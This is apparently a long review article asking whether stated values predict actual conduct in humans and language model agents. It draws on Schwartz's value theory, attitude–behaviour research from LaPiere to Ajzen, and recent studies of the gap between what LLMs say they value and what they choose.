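# Do stated values predict conduct in humans and language model agents?

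## What does it mean to summarise an agent's goals?

A goal summary is a short description of what an agent pursues, meant to predict its conduct in situations that nobody has observed yet. The easiest way to get one is to ask the agent, but this is risky because the agent may not act on the values it states. Psychologists distinguish what people say they value from what they do, and AI researchers now make the same distinction for large language models. An agent's stated values are those it reports in a questionnaire, an interview or a direct answer, and its enacted values are those an observer infers from its choices or actions. The disagreement between them is the stated–enacted gap, also called the value–action or knowledge–action gap.

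Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave 47 Americans and ten models a questionnaire about their values. The same people and models then read dilemmas from Reddit and chose one of four actions for each, with each action meant to express a different value. In one dilemma, a separated parent learns that their three-year-old's father will take the boy to his new partner's house, where there is a bouncy castle, although the parents had agreed to talk before either introduced someone new. The parent can insist on a say in all such plans, propose a meeting to go over the agreement, focus on the fun the boy will have, or remind the father of the family traditions they both promised to uphold. Huang and colleagues do not report which value each option expresses, but the last seems to express tradition.

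Suppose a participant and a model both say that a person who follows family custom is very much like them. If their answers predict their choices, both should lean towards the reminder about family traditions. Across all the dilemmas, answers and choices correlated only weakly, at 0.41 for the people and 0.32 for the models. The choices were also hypothetical, so no one had to act on them.

A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text before it. Developers first train it to continue large amounts of human writing, then train it further to answer as an assistant. The text it receives is the prompt, and a company that builds a product on the model usually puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, at the top. A session is one conversation, and a new session starts without the earlier text. Huang and colleagues sent each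 query to the models separately, so a model had no record of its questionnaire answers when it responded to a dilemma. The human participants could remember their answers and try to act consistently with them, which makes the comparison between models and people uneven.

Engineers use "agent" for a model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, software carries it out, and the result comes back as new text. Such a system can delete a file or send an email. Its conduct therefore includes performing tasks, sometimes with real effects, and an observer can learn more from this than from its answer to a multiple-choice question.

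### Ten values and how to score them

Most research on stated values in people, and much of the research on them in models, uses a list of ten values by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He derives the ten values from three needs that every society has to meet: people's biological needs, coordination between people, and the group's survival.

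| Value | What it aims at | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | independent thought and action | openness to change |
| Stimulation | novelty, excitement, challenge | openness to change |
| Hedonism | pleasure for oneself | between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | success by social standards | self-enhancement |
| Power | status, control over people and resources | self-enhancement |
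| Security | safety and stability | conservation |
| Conformity | restraint of impulses that upset others or break norms | conservation |
| Tradition | respect for inherited custom and religion | conservation |
| Benevolence | welfare of people close to one | self-transcendence |
| Universalism | welfare of all people and of nature | self-transcendence |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together, as when personal success also brings authority over others. Opposite values conflict, so someone who always seeks novelty will have trouble keeping up old customs. The theory therefore predicts that if an attitude goes with one value, it will go less and less with the others towards the opposite side of the circle. Schwartz illustrates this with a survey that asked more than 35,000 Europeans whether gay people should be free to live as they wish. People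 who valued universalism and hedonism tended to agree, while those who valued conformity and tradition tended to disagree. However, the survey compared stated values with stated attitudes, so it doesn't show whether either predicts conduct.

The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures the ten values indirectly. Huang and colleagues used its 40-item version, in which respondents read short portraits of imaginary people and rate on a six-point scale how much each person is like them. One portrait, in paraphrase, describes somebody who cares a great deal about helping those around them, and a high rating counts towards benevolence.

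GESIS, a German social science institute, explains how to score the 21-item version used in the European Social Survey. The researcher averages the items for each value, then subtracts the respondent's average over all items to get a centred score. Suppose one respondent gives benevolence a 6 and averages 5.5 over all items, while another gives it a 5 and averages 3.5. Their centred scores are 0.5 and 1.5, so benevolence ranks higher among the second respondent's priorities than among the first's, despite the lower mark. Centring removes one kind of response bias, the habit of favouring one end of the scale whatever the item. It also means that nobody can score high on everything. The ten centred scores together are the agent's value profile.

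The portraits name no workplace, family or other setting. Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that this is deliberate, because the theory treats basic values as the same in every setting. He allows that a person's priorities in a particular situation may vary around their general ones. *Revisiting the Trans-situationality of Values in Schwartz’s Portrait Values Questionnaire* (2019) reports a small test of this assumption with 52 students in Austria and 61 in South Africa. They filled in the ordinary questionnaire, then a version with home in mind, and two weeks later one with university in mind. The students appeared to hold the same set of values throughout but ranked them somewhat differently depending on the setting. Part of the change at university may be due to the two-week delay.

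### Correlation and reliability

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At 1, one set rises in a straight line as the other rises, and at −1, it falls in a straight line as the other rises. At 0, a straight line doesn't help predict one set from the other.

Stated values and choices can be correlated within one agent or across agents. A profile correlation compares one agent's ten questionnaire scores with, for example, the ten rates at which that agent picked each value in the dilemmas. A between-agent correlation takes a single value, such as benevolence, and measures whether people who rate it higher than others do also choose it more often than others do. People in most societies rank care for those close to them near the top and dominance near the bottom. If everyone does this both on the questionnaire and in their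 choices, every profile correlation will be high, even if benevolence scores do not predict which of two people will be kinder. The 0.41 and 0.32 above are profile correlations, so they do not show whether differences between agents in stated values predict differences in their choices.

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that repeats when someone repeats the measurement; the rest is noise. Schwartz reports an average reliability of 0.64 (range 0.47 to 0.75) for the ten values of the 40-item questionnaire, based on how well the items for each value agree in a single sitting. Roughly a third of the differences between people on a typical value is therefore noise. Noise in the measure of either values or conduct lowers the correlation between them, even if people always act on their values.

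### Five kinds of consistency

People who call an agent "consistent" may mean any of five things, and they often present evidence for one as evidence for the others.

Consistency on repetition means giving the same answer when asked the same question again. Huang and colleagues repeated five earlier dilemmas in the human survey with the options reordered, and people matched their first choice 69.4% of the time. Random guessing among the four options would match 25% of the time. Predicting people's repeat answers from their first answers would therefore be wrong about three times in ten. A model's consistency depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, but raising it from zero to 1.0 did not significantly change how often four of the models chose each value.

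An answer is consistent under rewording if it stays the same when the phrasing changes. The models' statements were less consistent than their choices. Across five versions of the instructions, questionnaire scores varied by 9.3% of their average, compared with 2.5% for choices in dilemmas. But the models' questionnaire profiles barely changed in a Chinese translation, with correlations of 0.95 or more between the two languages.

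For a person, consistency over time means consistency over months and years. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, do not change between sessions unless somebody retrains it. But the length of the conversation can change, and so can the version that the company serves under the same name.

A goal summary is meant to apply to new situations, so it needs consistency across contexts more than any other kind. The models' choices in dilemmas about relationships and ethics formed one cluster, and their choices in dilemmas about work, money and education formed another. A profile based on one cluster would somewhat mislead readers about the other.

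An agent's statements can also be consistent or inconsistent with its actions. An agent could say that it values honesty however and wherever it was asked, yet lie whenever it gained by lying. Its statements would be consistent with each other but not with its conduct. Conversely, a woman might be ambitious at work and self-effacing at home, and accurately describe herself that way. Her statements match her conduct, but no single ranking of her values predicts what she will do in both places, so a good summary of her goals has to mention the setting.

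### When a goal summary earns its place

A summary of an agent's goals is useful if it predicts unseen conduct better than we could by knowing only how the average agent behaves or only what situation the agent is in. We can predict that a driver will stop at a red light from the situation alone. We can usually guess that a stranger will put friends before power, because nearly everybody does. A summary of one particular agent has to predict correctly when that agent will depart from both kinds of expectation.

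The dilemma study shows how demanding this test is. The rates at which any two of the ten models chose the various values correlated at 0.99 or above, so someone who knew the average model's choices would have gained almost nothing from a separate summary of any one model. The averages for people and models also correlated at 0.99. One plausible reason is that some options were better advice than others, in which case a description of the dilemma would be enough to predict most choices. Individual people differed far more, with correlations between pairs ranging from −0.79 to 0.98. A summary of an individual could therefore improve predictions about people, though some of the spread must come from the noise in about a hundred choices per person.

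The idea of judging goals by their predictive use comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) he considered systems whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. His method, which he called the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. According to *Dennett's Ark*, a review in the London Review of Books of his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he justifies the method by arguing that it works where other ways of predicting do worse, sometimes even for a thermostat. This justification does not depend on whether the thing "really" has beliefs. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), by his critic Stephen Stich, quotes him as holding that some computers are undeniably intentional systems, whatever one thinks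 about computers having thoughts.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full listing, whether or not anyone has found that description. By this criterion, goals need not exist only in the mind of an observer. His example is a picture of 900 dots that form alternating black and white bars, with some random specks. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule for the bars and a list of the exceptions often takes fewer. With enough specks, the list of exceptions becomes so long that the rule saves nothing.

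The picture also shows that a noisy pattern can still be useful. If chance flips a quarter of the dots, even an ideal code needs about 730 of the 900 bits, so the saving is modest. Yet someone who knows the rule will guess any given dot correctly three times in four, compared with one in two for someone who doesn't. Dennett makes a similar point about chess, where seeing what an opponent wants usually rules out only about ninety per cent of the legal moves. A goal summary can be useful in the same way, but it has to predict conduct that nobody has seen yet, because a clever enough description can always be fitted to conduct already on record.

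Not everyone accepts that predictive success is enough. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that the pattern must in the end be one of structures in the brain, and Ned Block imagined a machine that converses sensibly by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Its behaviour invites talk of goals, but nothing inside it corresponds to wanting anything. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, add a worry specific to language models: training on human writing teaches them to sound like creatures with intentions, so their text is weak evidence of having any. (They go on to look inside a coding model, and find a representation of its next sub-goal before it acts.)

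The objection is strongest when applied to new situations. Two systems can behave alike in every test so far for different internal reasons, then behave differently when circumstances change. An internal representation that steers conduct would be a good reason to expect a summary of an agent's goals to hold in new situations, but we would still need to test whether it does. For people, whose brains nobody can yet read in that detail, such tests are most of the available evidence.

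### Who is the agent?

Summarising an agent's goals requires deciding what counts as the agent. This question rarely arises for a person, who has the same body and memory when answering a questionnaire and when making a choice, even if she is more ambitious at work than at home. With a language model, "the agent" could mean the weights, the version on sale in a given month, the weights under a particular system prompt, a persona (the character the model presents) or a single session.

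Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, found that the result depends on whether a model is treated as one individual, as most earlier work had done, or as a population. They gave six models of that period a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire hundreds of times, with all the items in one session each time. They then tested whether each session resembled one person and whether the sessions together resembled a human population. With plain instructions, the sessions did not. When the prompt told the model to answer as a person who holds a particular value, both the ranking of values and the correlations between them were close to human data. The same weights could therefore produce hundreds of value profiles that were each coherent but incompatible with one another. The models are now old, but the same ambiguity applies to newer ones.

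Models' choices also change with the persona they are given. When Huang and colleagues told four of their models which value to look for, the models picked the matching option 88.7% of the time on average. When they told the models to impersonate someone who held that value, accuracy fell by no more than 3.9% on average for any model. One sentence of instruction was enough to determine most of the choices that a questionnaire had predicted poorly.

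"Claude values honesty" is more ambiguous than the same statement about a person, because it could describe the weights under any instruction or only the default persona of one version. A few thousand dilemmas can test only the claim about the default persona. A summary of the weights would have to cover every persona that a prompt can produce and say which values appear under which conditions. A summary of one session may be accurate but apply for less than an hour. The problem is worse for an agent with tools, because a long job can span many sessions, connected only by the notes the agent saves in one session for the next.

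## How well do people's stated values predict what they do?

Social psychologists have studied this question since the 1930s, mostly by looking at attitudes rather than values. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as a church, a job or an ethnic group, whereas a value in Schwartz's sense is a broad aim like security. Attitudes are more closely tied to particular acts than values are, so if attitudes fail to predict conduct, values are unlikely to predict it either. Nearly all the figures in this literature are between-agent correlations, which compare people with one another.

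### LaPiere's letter and Wicker's review

In the early 1930s, when prejudice against Chinese people was strong in the United States, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the country with a young Chinese couple. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and auto-camps, and only one turned them away. Six months after each visit, LaPiere wrote to the proprietor and asked, "Will you accept members of the Chinese race as guests in your establishment?" (quoted in Frymier and Nadler, 2017, *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors*). Of the 128 establishments that replied, 118 said no.

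The letter and the visit differed in too many ways for LaPiere's study to prove that people don't act on their attitudes, though textbooks often present it as proof. Whoever answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple. The letter concerned a whole ethnic group, while the person at the desk saw two particular customers with a white man beside them. Refusing them in the lobby would also have meant a scene and a lost sale, so it was harder than refusing by post. Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus Actions* that later writers also misread LaPiere. By "attitude" he meant a tendency to act in a certain way, so he treated the visit as evidence of the attitude and was criticizing the questionnaire as a way to measure it.

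The study also has too little variation to show that statements fail to predict deeds. Almost every proprietor wrote no and almost every one served the couple, so we can't tell whether the few who replied favourably were also more welcoming. LaPiere did find that proprietors were far more hospitable in person than on paper. A forecaster who knew the size of that average difference could correct for it. But if people's statements were uncorrelated with their conduct, no correction would make those statements useful for predicting who would act differently from whom.

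A more recent study found a similar difference in level. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) describes how Howerton and colleagues contacted bed and breakfasts in 2012 to book a honeymoon room. Owners declined or ignored more emails when the sender was a man with a male partner. A different sample of owners, reached by phone, accepted every request regardless of the caller's apparent orientation.

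Stronger evidence that attitudes predict behavior poorly came from studies of people who differed in both. In 1937 Corey measured college students' attitudes to cheating at the start of a semester, then let them mark their own tests, which gave him a record of actual cheating. The attitudes and the cheating were virtually uncorrelated. In 1969 Wicker reviewed 42 such studies and found that the correlations were "rarely above .30" and often near zero, though a few reached about 0.60. He also doubted that people have stable underlying attitudes that shape both what they say and what they do.

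Critics objected that Wicker had relied on laboratory experiments and neglected surveys, such as those in which people's attitudes to candidates closely predicted their votes. In 1976, Schuman and Johnson reviewed a broader set of studies in *Attitudes and Behavior*. Most of the correlations they found were positive and large enough to suggest that attitudes matter, but too small for an attitude score to replace a measure of behaviour.

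### Matching the statement to the act

In 1977 Ajzen and Fishbein proposed that the correlations were low because researchers had been comparing statements and acts of very different breadth. Any single act consists of an action towards a target, in a context, at a time. For example, a person might enroll (action) in a continuing education course (target) at the local college (context) the next time it runs (time). A statement should predict the act well only if it specifies the same four elements at the same level of detail.

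Many early studies fell far short of this. In one, researchers measured white participants' general attitudes to African Americans, then tested whether those attitudes predicted if a participant would sign a petition for longer library hours after watching a black or a white stranger sign it or refuse. Views on race are only one of many things that might affect whether someone signs, and views on library hours probably matter more.

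Frymier and Nadler describe a study in which Davidson and Jaccard asked 244 women four questions, each narrower than the one before, and then followed up to see which of them used birth control pills over the next two years.

| Attitude towards | Correlation with using the pill over two years |
|---|---|
| birth control | 0.083 |
| birth control pills | 0.323 |
| using birth control pills | 0.525 |
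| using birth control pills in the next two years | 0.572 |

Every row covers the same women and the same behaviour, and only the question changes. The correlation rises from almost zero to more than 0.5. Most of that rise comes from asking about the pill specifically and then about using it, and very little comes from adding the date.

Ajzen and Fishbein found that attitudes predicted behaviour better when the attitude measured closely matched the behaviour. Across the studies they reviewed, closeness of match correlated at 0.83 with the strength of the link between attitude and behaviour, though this figure depends partly on how they judged a match. Kraus (1995) relied less on judgement by pooling eight studies that varied the match and held everything else constant. In those studies, attitudes to the specific behaviour correlated with it at 0.54, compared with 0.13 for attitudes to the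 general object.

Under the matching principle, attitudes predict an act better when they specify the same action, target, context and time, but attitudes that specific make poor goal summaries. A woman who says how she feels about using the pill over the next two years is nearly forecasting whether she will use it. Her answer is little help in predicting what else she will do, which is the purpose of a goal summary. Schwartz's values specify none of the four elements, so by Ajzen and Fishbein's reasoning they should predict any single act poorly, though perhaps a total over many acts much better.

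### From intention to act

Ajzen later built these ideas into the theory of planned behaviour, which describes how a person's beliefs lead to a specific act, such as cycling to work next month.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to cycle. She has beliefs about what cycling would lead to. Each belief has a strength, *b*, and each outcome has a value to her, *e*. Her attitude is the sum of the products, Σ*b*ᵢ*e*ᵢ. If she is 90% sure that cycling would make her fitter, which she rates at +2, and 80% sure that she would arrive sweaty, which she rates at −1, the sum is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0, a mildly favourable attitude. A second sum gives the subjective norm, which is the social pressure she feels. For each person who matters to her, it multiplies how strongly she thinks that person would approve by how much she wants to comply with them. A third sum gives perceived behavioural control, which is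 how easy or hard she expects cycling to be, given the hills, the weather and the state of her bicycle.

In Ajzen's model, attitude, norm and perceived control together determine a person's intention, which leads to the act. Ajzen argues that perceived control also affects the act directly, because circumstances can block even a firm intention and people who feel in control try harder.

*Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour* (Armitage and Conner, 2001) pooled 185 tests of the theory. Attitude, norm and perceived control, in the best weighted combination, correlated with intention at 0.63. Intention and perceived control together correlated with later behaviour at 0.52. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation between people that the predictors explain, about 39% for intention and 27% for behaviour. Intention was the main predictor of behaviour, with a correlation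 of 0.47 by itself, and perceived control added only about two percentage points to the share explained.

So a well-matched statement of intention predicts behaviour a good deal better than the attitudes in Wicker's review did. But most of the behaviour in these tests was self-reported. Only 63 tests measured behaviour after the intention. In 44 of these, participants reported what they had done, and the correlation was 0.55, which accounts for 31% of the differences between people. In the other 19, the behaviour was observed or taken from records, and the correlation was 0.44, which accounts for about 20%.

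One likely reason for the drop is that people report both their intentions and their behavior themselves. Someone who wants to look healthy, or honestly thinks of herself as healthy, will overstate both how much she intends to exercise and how much she did, so her two answers will agree more closely than her actual intention and exercise do. In an extreme case, Hessing, Elffers and Weigel (1988), whose study Armitage and Conner describe, found that people's attitudes to tax evasion correlated with the evasion they admitted to but not at all with official documents on the same people, even though the researchers had taken great care over anonymity.

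Intentions also predict behaviour less well as time passes. In one set of studies on condom use, which Ajzen and colleagues cite, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 after a month and 0.12 after a year. Across a wider range of behaviours, the correlation fell less, from 0.65 within a day to 0.40 after a year or more. Sheeran, Orbell and Trafimow (1999) measured stability directly by asking students twice, five weeks apart, how much they intended to study over the winter vacation. Intention correlated with reported studying at 0.58 among students whose intentions had held steady, and at 0.08 among those whose intentions had shifted. Asking people again later can therefore reveal a lot about how far to trust what they say.

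None of these correlations shows that intentions cause behaviour, since habit or circumstance could produce both. Better evidence comes from the 47 experiments gathered by Webb and Sheeran (2006), in which researchers changed people's intentions. On average, intentions moved by 0.66 of a standard deviation and behaviour then moved by 0.36. That is respectable evidence of a causal effect, though the change in behaviour was a little over half what would be expected if people did whatever they intended.

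When an action is socially desirable, "I won't do it" is much better evidence of what a person will do than "I will", a difference that a single correlation coefficient doesn't show. In research on condom use, cancer screening and exercise, between 26% and 57% of people who intended to act did not, while those without the intention rarely acted.

### Values and everyday behaviour

Values are especially hard to match to behaviour because a value names no particular act. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) addresses this with a method adapted from research on personality traits. Researchers choose in advance everyday behaviours that should mainly express one value, find out how often each person performs them, and correlate that frequency with the importance the person gives to the value. In the paper's three studies, participants and people who knew them well reported the frequencies,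 and researchers did not observe the behaviour directly.

The strength of the relation depended heavily on the value. Stimulation and tradition related strongly to the behaviours that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction related moderately, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. This is a problem for a goal summary, because most people put benevolence near the top of their values, yet it was among the least useful for predicting differences in their behaviour.

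Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms may explain why some values correlate only weakly with behavior. If nearly everyone helps their relatives to avoid disapproval, then helping relatives doesn't distinguish people who value benevolence highly from those who value it less. Nobody has to seek out novelty, so those who do are mostly people who want it. On this account, a weak correlation arises because people with different values have the same outside reason to behave alike, rather than because they act against their values.

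Wallace, Paulson and colleagues (2005), in *Which Behaviors Do Attitudes Predict?*, pooled 797 studies and found that attitudes predict behaviour less well when people feel pressure to perform it or find it difficult. The correlation between attitudes and behaviour was 0.41 at average levels of pressure and difficulty. People's values should therefore predict their behaviour best when they are free to choose and the choice is easy to carry out.

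Another reason the usual figures may understate the relation between values and behavior is that an ordinary correlation gives one number for everybody. In *Are Value–Behavior Relations Stronger than Previously Thought?* (2022), Lee, Bardi, Schwartz and others estimated the correlation separately at different points along the scale of importance, from people who care little about a value to people who care a great deal. It was stronger at the upper end. If this holds, a person's highest priorities predict their behavior better than the rest of their profile does. Someone who prizes tradition will probably behave in traditional ways, while someone indifferent to it might still go to every family gathering for the company or the food.

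Participants in this study reported their own behaviour as well as their values, so the pattern could arise because people for whom a value is central are also keenest to describe themselves as living by it. A study by Sivacek and Crano (1982) offers some reassurance, although it concerned an attitude rather than a value. Students gave their opinion of a proposed graduation exam, and the researchers then recorded whether they signed a petition against it, volunteered for the campaign and pledged hours of help. Correlations between opinions and single actions ranged from 0.24 to 0.42 among the third of students whom the exam would affect least, and from 0.60 to 0.74 among the third whom it would affect most. So a stronger personal stake can go with closer agreement between opinions and actions even when people don't report their own behaviour.

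Collecting self-reports of behaviour in real time can improve them. Skimina and colleagues (2019) collected both real-time and retrospective reports in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior*. A person asked what she is doing now has less to remember and less opportunity to revise her account. But she still chooses how to describe her behaviour, and she is the same person who filled in the values questionnaire. Ratings by a partner or friend avoid relying on one person for both measures, but they miss whatever the rater never sees. They also aren't fully independent, because friends hear what a person claims to value and may rate accordingly.

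### Choices on paper and choices with consequences

Researchers can avoid self-reports of past behaviour by presenting people with a choice and recording their answers. But if the choice is hypothetical, people are still only saying what they would do. Several experiments have compared such answers with what people do when the consequences are real.

Ajzen, Brown and Carvajal (2004) asked people whether they would contribute to a scholarship fund, both hypothetically and with real payment. Some agreed when the question was hypothetical but declined when they would have to pay. In 1963, the psychologist Donald Campbell had proposed that such inconsistencies arise because saying and doing express the same underlying disposition but differ in difficulty, so people with a moderate disposition will do the easy thing and not the hard one. On this view, LaPiere's proprietors were prejudiced enough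 to refuse in writing but not in person. Campbell called the inconsistency only apparent, because the strength of a person's disposition and the difficulty of each response would together predict both responses.

Campbell's idea, if correct, would be very good news for goal summaries. The scholarship study counts against it, however, because the people who agreed on paper and then declined to pay had attitudes no less favourable than those who agreed both times. Kaiser and Byrka found more support for it in environmental behaviour. They ranked 50 behaviours by difficulty, estimated each person's overall commitment, and could use the two measures to predict how likely the person was to perform a given behaviour. Ajzen and colleagues call these results encouraging but want to see them in other domains, and conclude that Campbell's idea cannot explain every case.

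In *What We Say and What We Do* (FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2012), participants had to choose between keeping money and sparing another person painful electric shocks. People who faced the choice for real kept more of the money than people who only imagined it. In a second study, the imagined version was made more and more detailed, and people's answers moved step by step towards the real behaviour. Some of the gap therefore came from what the bare hypothetical question left out, including how tempting the money would be, which suggests that the matching principle applies to context too.

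Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested a dilemma that moral psychologists had used for decades almost entirely on paper. Participants stood before two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The five mice would receive a painful shock unless the participant pressed a button, which would shock the single mouse instead. No mouse was shocked, but the participants did not know that. A separate group considered the same dilemma as a hypothetical question and were twice as likely to say they would not press the button. Participants who faced the real cages had also answered a set of standard hypothetical dilemmas. Their answers did not predict who pressed the button, but did partly predict how people felt and thought about the decision.

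These two failures are separate. The groups differed in level, as in LaPiere's study, and a forecaster could allow for that. The missing link between a person's answers and her own later choice is a worse problem, because adjusting the average can't identify which people will press. But the test was also severe, since the standard dilemmas mostly concern human lives, while the real choice concerned shocks to mice and each person made it only once. Ajzen and Fishbein would have expected a weak correlation from such a loose match.

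People in these experiments didn't consistently behave worse than their statements suggested, so one can't discount every statement by the same amount. FeldmanHall's participants were more selfish in reality than in hypothetical choices. LaPiere's proprietors were more welcoming than they had said they would be. In the mouse experiment, people were more willing to harm one animal to spare five when the choice seemed real, and whether that is better or worse depends on one's ethics. Real consequences involve money, embarrassment, urgency and the sight of a victim, which push behavior in different directions in different situations.

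### When the behavioural measure is the weaker one

The comparisons so far use what people do to test what they say. Research on risk taking gives reason to question this approach. In *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of three types. Some asked people how willing they were to take risks. Others were laboratory tasks with real money at stake, such as pumping up a virtual balloon that pays more as it grows and nothing if it bursts. The rest asked how often people did risky things, such as smoking.

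What people said about their willingness to take risks correlated only weakly with what they did in the laboratory tasks. This may not show a gap between what people say and do, because the tasks also agreed poorly with each other. If someone looks bold in the balloon task but cautious when choosing between lotteries, it isn't clear what either task measures, and we can hardly expect a questionnaire to predict both. The self-reports agreed well with each other, enough for Frey and colleagues to extract a general factor of risk preference, which was also related to the risky activities in people's lives. When 109 of the participants returned after six months, their scores on this factor had changed little.

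The behavioural task may well be the weaker measure, even though it records real choices for real money, because it captures only a few minutes of one unusual activity. A person who rates her willingness to take risks can draw on years of driving, spending and making decisions about her health. By the matching principle, a broad self-description should predict broad patterns in her life better than it predicts her choices in one game.

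Measures that try to get around what people say have also predicted behaviour poorly. If people hide their true attitudes, a measure they can't control should predict behaviour better. Early attempts used pupil dilation, sweating palms and disguised questionnaires, but direct questions did better in the few tests conducted. Later researchers used reaction times, most famously in the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair social groups with good or bad words. A meta-analysis by Oswald and colleagues (2013), reported by Ajzen and colleagues, found that this test correlated with behaviour in matters of race and ethnicity at 0.14, compared with 0.19 for direct questions. Both correlations are very low. The test does better with some behaviour that people don't monitor, such as eye contact, but forecasters seldom need to predict that kind of behaviour.

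In Frey's study, participants reported their own smoking and other risky activities, so the agreement between their stated risk preference and their behaviour outside the laboratory may partly reflect the use of self-reports for both, as in the tax study. The stability over six months doesn't remove this doubt, because people can hold a mistaken picture of themselves for years. Finding out whether the questionnaire or the task is more accurate would require comparing both with records that the participants did not write, such as insurance claims, speeding fines or medical tests for nicotine.

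## Do people act alike from one situation to the next?

In Frey's study of risk taking, people's results on one laboratory task poorly predicted their results on another. Psychologists have argued since the 1920s about the broader question of how well conduct in one situation predicts conduct in another, in what they now call the person–situation debate.

Researchers usually measure consistency with a between-agent correlation. For example, they check whether people who are more honest than others in a classroom are also more honest than others at a party.

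### Honesty tests and Mischel's ceiling

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when they thought nobody would find out. In one test, the researchers secretly recorded the children's answers, then returned the papers with a key and let the children mark their own work. Any altered answer counted as cheating. In another, children had to shut their eyes and write numbers inside small circles, which is so hard that a child who did it well must have peeped. In a third, children could pocket a coin that seemed to have been left in a puzzle box by accident. Because the study measured what children actually did, it is better evidence about conduct than most of the self-reports that came later.

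Hartshorne and May reported in 1928 that pairs of tests of children's honesty correlated at only about 0.2 on average. Similar tests correlated more strongly, and the correlation fell as the researchers changed the task or moved it out of the classroom. Few children were consistently honest or consistently dishonest. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is mostly a collection of habits tied to particular situations, rather than a single trait that children have to different degrees.

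Forty years later, Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) that the same was true of personality in general. He reviewed studies that compared people's behaviour with their answers to personality questionnaires or with their behaviour in other situations. The correlations seldom exceeded about 0.30, a limit that later writers raised to 0.40. Mischel called the idea of broad traits "untenable", with the possible exception of intelligence. According to W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate*, other psychologists emphatically disagreed, including many heavily invested in personality testing.

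Some critics said that Mischel's review was too short to be fair and relied on laboratory studies, where people have little freedom to act as they normally would. Others asked what he was comparing 0.40 with. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of famous experiments on the power of situations into correlations, including Stanley Milgram's, in which an experimenter ordered people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. These correlations were also around 0.40. Hardly anyone thinks the situations in Milgram's experiments had a negligible effect, so a correlation of 0.40 is not a good reason to call the effect of personality negligible.

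### What averaging can recover

Seymour Epstein offered a different reply in 1979. He argued that a single act is like a single exam question, which measures a student's knowledge poorly because so much else affects the answer. A child may leave the coin because she didn't notice it. Over many acts these accidents tend to cancel out. In four studies Epstein averaged people's behaviour over more and more events, and the averages became highly stable. This held for self-ratings, ratings by others and objective records.

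A formula predicts how much averaging helps. Suppose we score *k* acts by each of many people, put every act on a scale with a variance of 1, and find that any two acts correlate at *r*. The variance of a person's total is then *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*, because the *k* acts each contribute 1 and the pairs of acts contribute the rest. If we now score *k* other acts by the same people, the covariance between the two totals is *k*²*r*. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the two totals, and therefore between the two averages:

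*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from the early twentieth century. With *r* = 0.15 and *k* = 20, it gives 3 / 3.85, or about 0.78. So even when single acts barely predict one another, a score that combines 20 of them can distinguish people quite well.

A second formula gives the correlation between one statement and an average of many acts. If the statement correlates at *s* with each single act, then it correlates with the average of *k* acts at

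*S* = *s*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *s* and *r* both at 0.15 and *k* = 20, this comes to about 0.34.

| Acts in each average | Correlation between two averages | Correlation between a statement and one average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

As the number of acts grows, the correlation between two averages approaches 1, but the correlation with the statement cannot exceed *s*/√*r*, which is 0.39 here, because averaging removes noise from the acts but does not improve the statement. If a statement correlates at only 0.39 with a nearly noise-free average of someone's conduct, it is either a noisy measurement or about something else.

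The second formula also works for predicting one act from a record of past acts, with the single act in place of the statement. The average of twenty of a person's past acts correlates at 0.78 with the average of the next twenty, but at only 0.34 with the next act alone. Epstein's reply therefore supports using broad traits to predict how people behave on the whole, but Mischel's ceiling still applies to single acts.

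Hartshorne and May had already seen part of this when they compared a single test of deception to a single test of intelligence. They thought about ten tests would be enough to predict a child's average over ten similar ones. If single tests correlate at 0.2, the formula gives a correlation of 0.71 between averages of ten.

Averaging works only if the acts are related. Epstein warned that careless averaging loses information and can make a measure less reliable and less valid. If a researcher added up how often people arrive on time and how often they give to charity, the total might not predict either behavior.

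### Averages over days and averages over situations

Mischel and Philip Peake answered Epstein in 1982 with a study of 63 students at Carleton College in Minnesota. Undergraduates first named behaviours they thought showed conscientiousness in college life. Observers then recorded 19 measures of such behaviour, like coming to class and handing in work on time, repeatedly over a semester in places such as classrooms, dormitories and the library.

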